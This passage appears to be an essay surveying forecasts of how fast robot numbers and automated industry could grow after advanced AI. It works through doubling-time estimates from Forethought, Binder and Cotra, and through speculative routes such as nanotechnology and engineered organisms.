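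Converting car factories might let robot production skip several doublings. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates the potential output by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of that capacity carried over, the same factories could produce about 840 million robots a year. This suggests that metal and assembly lines are not the limit, but gearboxes would still be scarce, since a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them and car factories have no lines for making them.

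Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the whole expansion. They leave out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligence, so their figures are more useful for the first few years than for later ones.

### When robots build robots

Forethought calls the later period an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates because robots make more and better robots. It expects this to begin after AI has started to improve itself rapidly, and to go more slowly at first, because data on physical tasks are scarcer than data on office work. Building millions of robots would also take years even with a perfect design, whereas a trained AI can run as millions of copies at once.

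The first of its three stages needs no new robots. AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, and reorganises their factories. Forethought multiplies three rough estimates:

| Change | Effect on physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best ones | 2 times |
| Firms run more like the best ones | 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

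The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong suggests that this could happen within a few years. The total looks optimistic because better direction cannot get ten times as much steel from the same furnaces, so much of the gain would have to wait for new equipment. The three effects also overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers.

In the second stage, robots replace human labour and can build more robots without it. Using two methods, Forethought tentatively estimates that their number would double about once a year with present technology.

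One estimate starts from factories. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all that output were more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

The other method starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. That figure assumes that the factories already exist. Including the need to build new ones quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human brainwork lowers it to about one. Forethought puts less weight on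 this method. It also describes the likely doubling time more loosely as "on the order of a few years", so one year is best read as the fast end of its estimate.

Binder reached a similar figure with much better data. The US government publishes tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and of the equipment each one holds. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything. With only one industry, the method is simple. If it takes $\tau$ units of output to build the capacity for one more unit a year, the economy can grow at a rate of $1/\tau$, and it doubles in

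$$\tau \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\tau \text{ years}$$

Binder solved the equivalent problem for all 402 industries and found that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and extra factories would have no workers. If people consumed half the output of the automated economy, it would double every 20 months. If they gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

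This requires AI that can do any job at a competitive cost, and robots for it to control, but not superintelligence or new technology. The first years would be slower, because hardly any automated factories exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast episode with Binder. In the Effective Altruism Forum post introducing it, the writer fairly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. Binder does argue that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, but the tables contain no evidence about that and only show what would follow if Lee were wrong about robots.

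### Smaller machines and engineered organisms

Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of things. The idea goes back to Drexler's assemblers, but Forethought bases its estimate of their speed on living things. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass and can take in material faster. Bacteria can copy themselves in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the fastest machines might double in number in days or weeks.

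Rats and fruit flies show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't build anything like a modern economy, so they don't show that something could do both.

Binder tested the limit another way in part 4 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by designing a solar power system to reproduce as quickly as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that need to last only a year. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it supplies an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in about 1.2 days. Including cables and converters raises that to 1.7 days. Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises it to 10.4 days.

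The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and the faster the system grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. If $g$ is the growth rate per day, the fastest possible growth satisfies

$$10.4\,g + 154\,g^2 = 1$$

The first term is the energy for the power system and the second is the energy for its factories. The solution is growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Across all of Binder's designs, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

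That limit applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains and might hold the economy back further. Binder thinks tiny machines that did everything on the spot, with no power lines, could perhaps double their energy supply in several days.

Even that would be slower than the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours. Algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances, so Binder doesn't think anything like them could power an economy. But his result implies that the second interval may never end if machines have to reproduce faster than the fastest organisms while also doing useful work. A fairer test would compare machines with animals of similar size or ability, such as rats.

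Engineered organisms might arrive before nanotechnology. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* at LessWrong proposed "biorobots" modeled on insects. Creatures like fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and metamorphosis rebuilds a body into a different form. Engineered insects could multiply while small, then merge and transform into large animals that build factories. These biorobots would not depend on global supply chains for gearboxes and chips.

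Most of the parts of this plan already exist in nature, which is an advantage over nanotechnology, whose feasibility is disputed. But nothing in nature merges thousands of insects into one large working animal, and designing a way to do it would take a far deeper understanding of biology than anyone has, so the plan probably needs superintelligence first. It would also make it harder to say when the second interval ends, since an engineered insect that outdoes natural ones is itself a living thing.

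Cotra and Lee both take such shortcuts seriously. Cotra imagines superintelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, and it could make AI self-sufficient before humanoid robots are any good. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find a shortcut, but that a new kind of technology might take decades to develop. They disagree about how much laboratory work an invention needs when the inventor is far cleverer than any person.

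### How many years of progress in one year?

Cotra's measure from February 2026 captures that difference directly as the number of years of ordinary technical progress made per calendar year once AI does all of scientists' intellectual work. As an illustration, she assumes AI reaches that point in 2028.

| View | What drives progress | What physical technology does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves its own software for some months | Changes little at first, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or days |
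| Slow takeoff | AI improves itself only once machines also make its chips, power and robots | Speeds up visibly before AI has fully automated science, and transforms the world within years |
| No takeoff | AI helps researchers modestly, or just offsets stagnation | Continues at about its present pace |

On the third view, economic growth stays near 2% a year or rises by perhaps half a percentage point.

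Asking when machines will surpass living things shifts the dispute from intelligence to things people can observe. On the slow view, robots and factories should be improving unusually quickly before AI takes over research. On the fast view, technology that would otherwise have taken centuries could be months away while factories are still ordinary, so a lack of visible change wouldn't show that it is far off.

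On this scale, Scott Alexander's median forecast puts AI at 100 within ten years of AGI, if it has the laboratories and factories.

For another rough estimate, suppose the number of laboratories doubles every year, like Binder's economy, and progress rises in proportion. The yardstick would reach 32 after five years and pass 100 in the seventh. Progress would be slower if discoveries get harder to find, and faster if AI needs fewer experiments. The fast view depends heavily on AI needing far fewer experiments, because laboratories could hardly multiply within weeks. Forethought also expects the need for physical equipment to delay some kinds of technology. Centuries of progress within days is therefore the least plausible part of the fast view, though these limits don't rule out decades of progress in a year.

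### From superintelligence to fast-breeding machines

Of these estimates, only Cotra's description of the fast view gives a time from superintelligence to technology as advanced as molecular machines. She was describing what some people believe, and she attached no probability to it. Forethought and Binder estimate growth rates starting from automated labour, whether or not superintelligence exists by then.

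Forethought's figures still allow an estimate of one part of the second interval, the time robots would take to reproduce as fast as animals. Companies learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. For computer chips, a fraction of one doubling has been enough, while some chemicals and farm products have needed ten doublings. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles.

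If $n$ doublings are enough to halve the doubling time, each doubling takes $2^{-1/n}$ times as long as the one before. Starting from one year, the time until robots double every month is

$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{12}}{1 - 2^{-1/n}} \text{ years}$$

| $n$ | Time until robots double monthly | Robots by then, starting from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 4.4 years | About 170 million |
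| 5 | 7.1 years | About 25 billion |

So robots would take roughly two to seven years to go from doubling once a year to doubling faster than rats do. If the first doubling took two years, every time in the table would also double. Doubling every month is near the slow end of the range that Binder's energy limit allows, so physics doesn't rule it out.

The calculation is fragile because it depends on learning continuing through an enormous increase in the number of robots. Forethought extended the same curves until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough to run about 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each. By then, Forethought's middle estimate for the doubling time was a few hours. Its most aggressive estimate was less than a second, which is absurd for anything that has to move material. Chips, factories or mines might also improve more slowly than robots and hold everything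 else back. A superintelligence could shorten the process by designing better machines from the start instead of waiting to learn from production.

Cotra has defined a sequence of milestones that comes closer to the full second interval. In a later 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to an industry if every person in it stopped working:

- **Adequacy:** machines could keep producing something, however little. No major industry has reached this point. Without people, tractors and harvesters would just stand in the fields.
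- **Parity:** losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, because a human partner only slows the computer down.

She applies the three tests first to AI research and then to AI production, which includes the mines, chip factories and power plants. She thinks an AI industry that had reached supremacy in production would also beat people at any physical task with a measurable result, from generating energy to mining ore. It would not necessarily beat other organisms, because a machine can make human miners unnecessary without being able to heal or reproduce as living things do.

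Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, or around 2031. In January she forecast that barely self-sufficient AI, which is roughly the same as adequacy in production, was more likely than not by early 2036. These dates suggest that she expects five years or less between AI that no longer benefits from human researchers and AI that no longer needs human labour. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one central date from another and combines forecasts from two essays. She thinks getting from there to production supremacy would mainly involve putting AI to work in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

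Robots could also spread through the economy before superintelligence arrives. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while less capable AI and robots spread through the economy. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s despite limits on robot production, which means it doubles about every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario.

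In that scenario, robots and factories have most of a decade to multiply before superintelligence arrives. The second interval could then be very short, because much of the physical work would already be done. If superintelligence came in 2030 instead, it would start with perhaps a few million humanoid robots and factories built for people.
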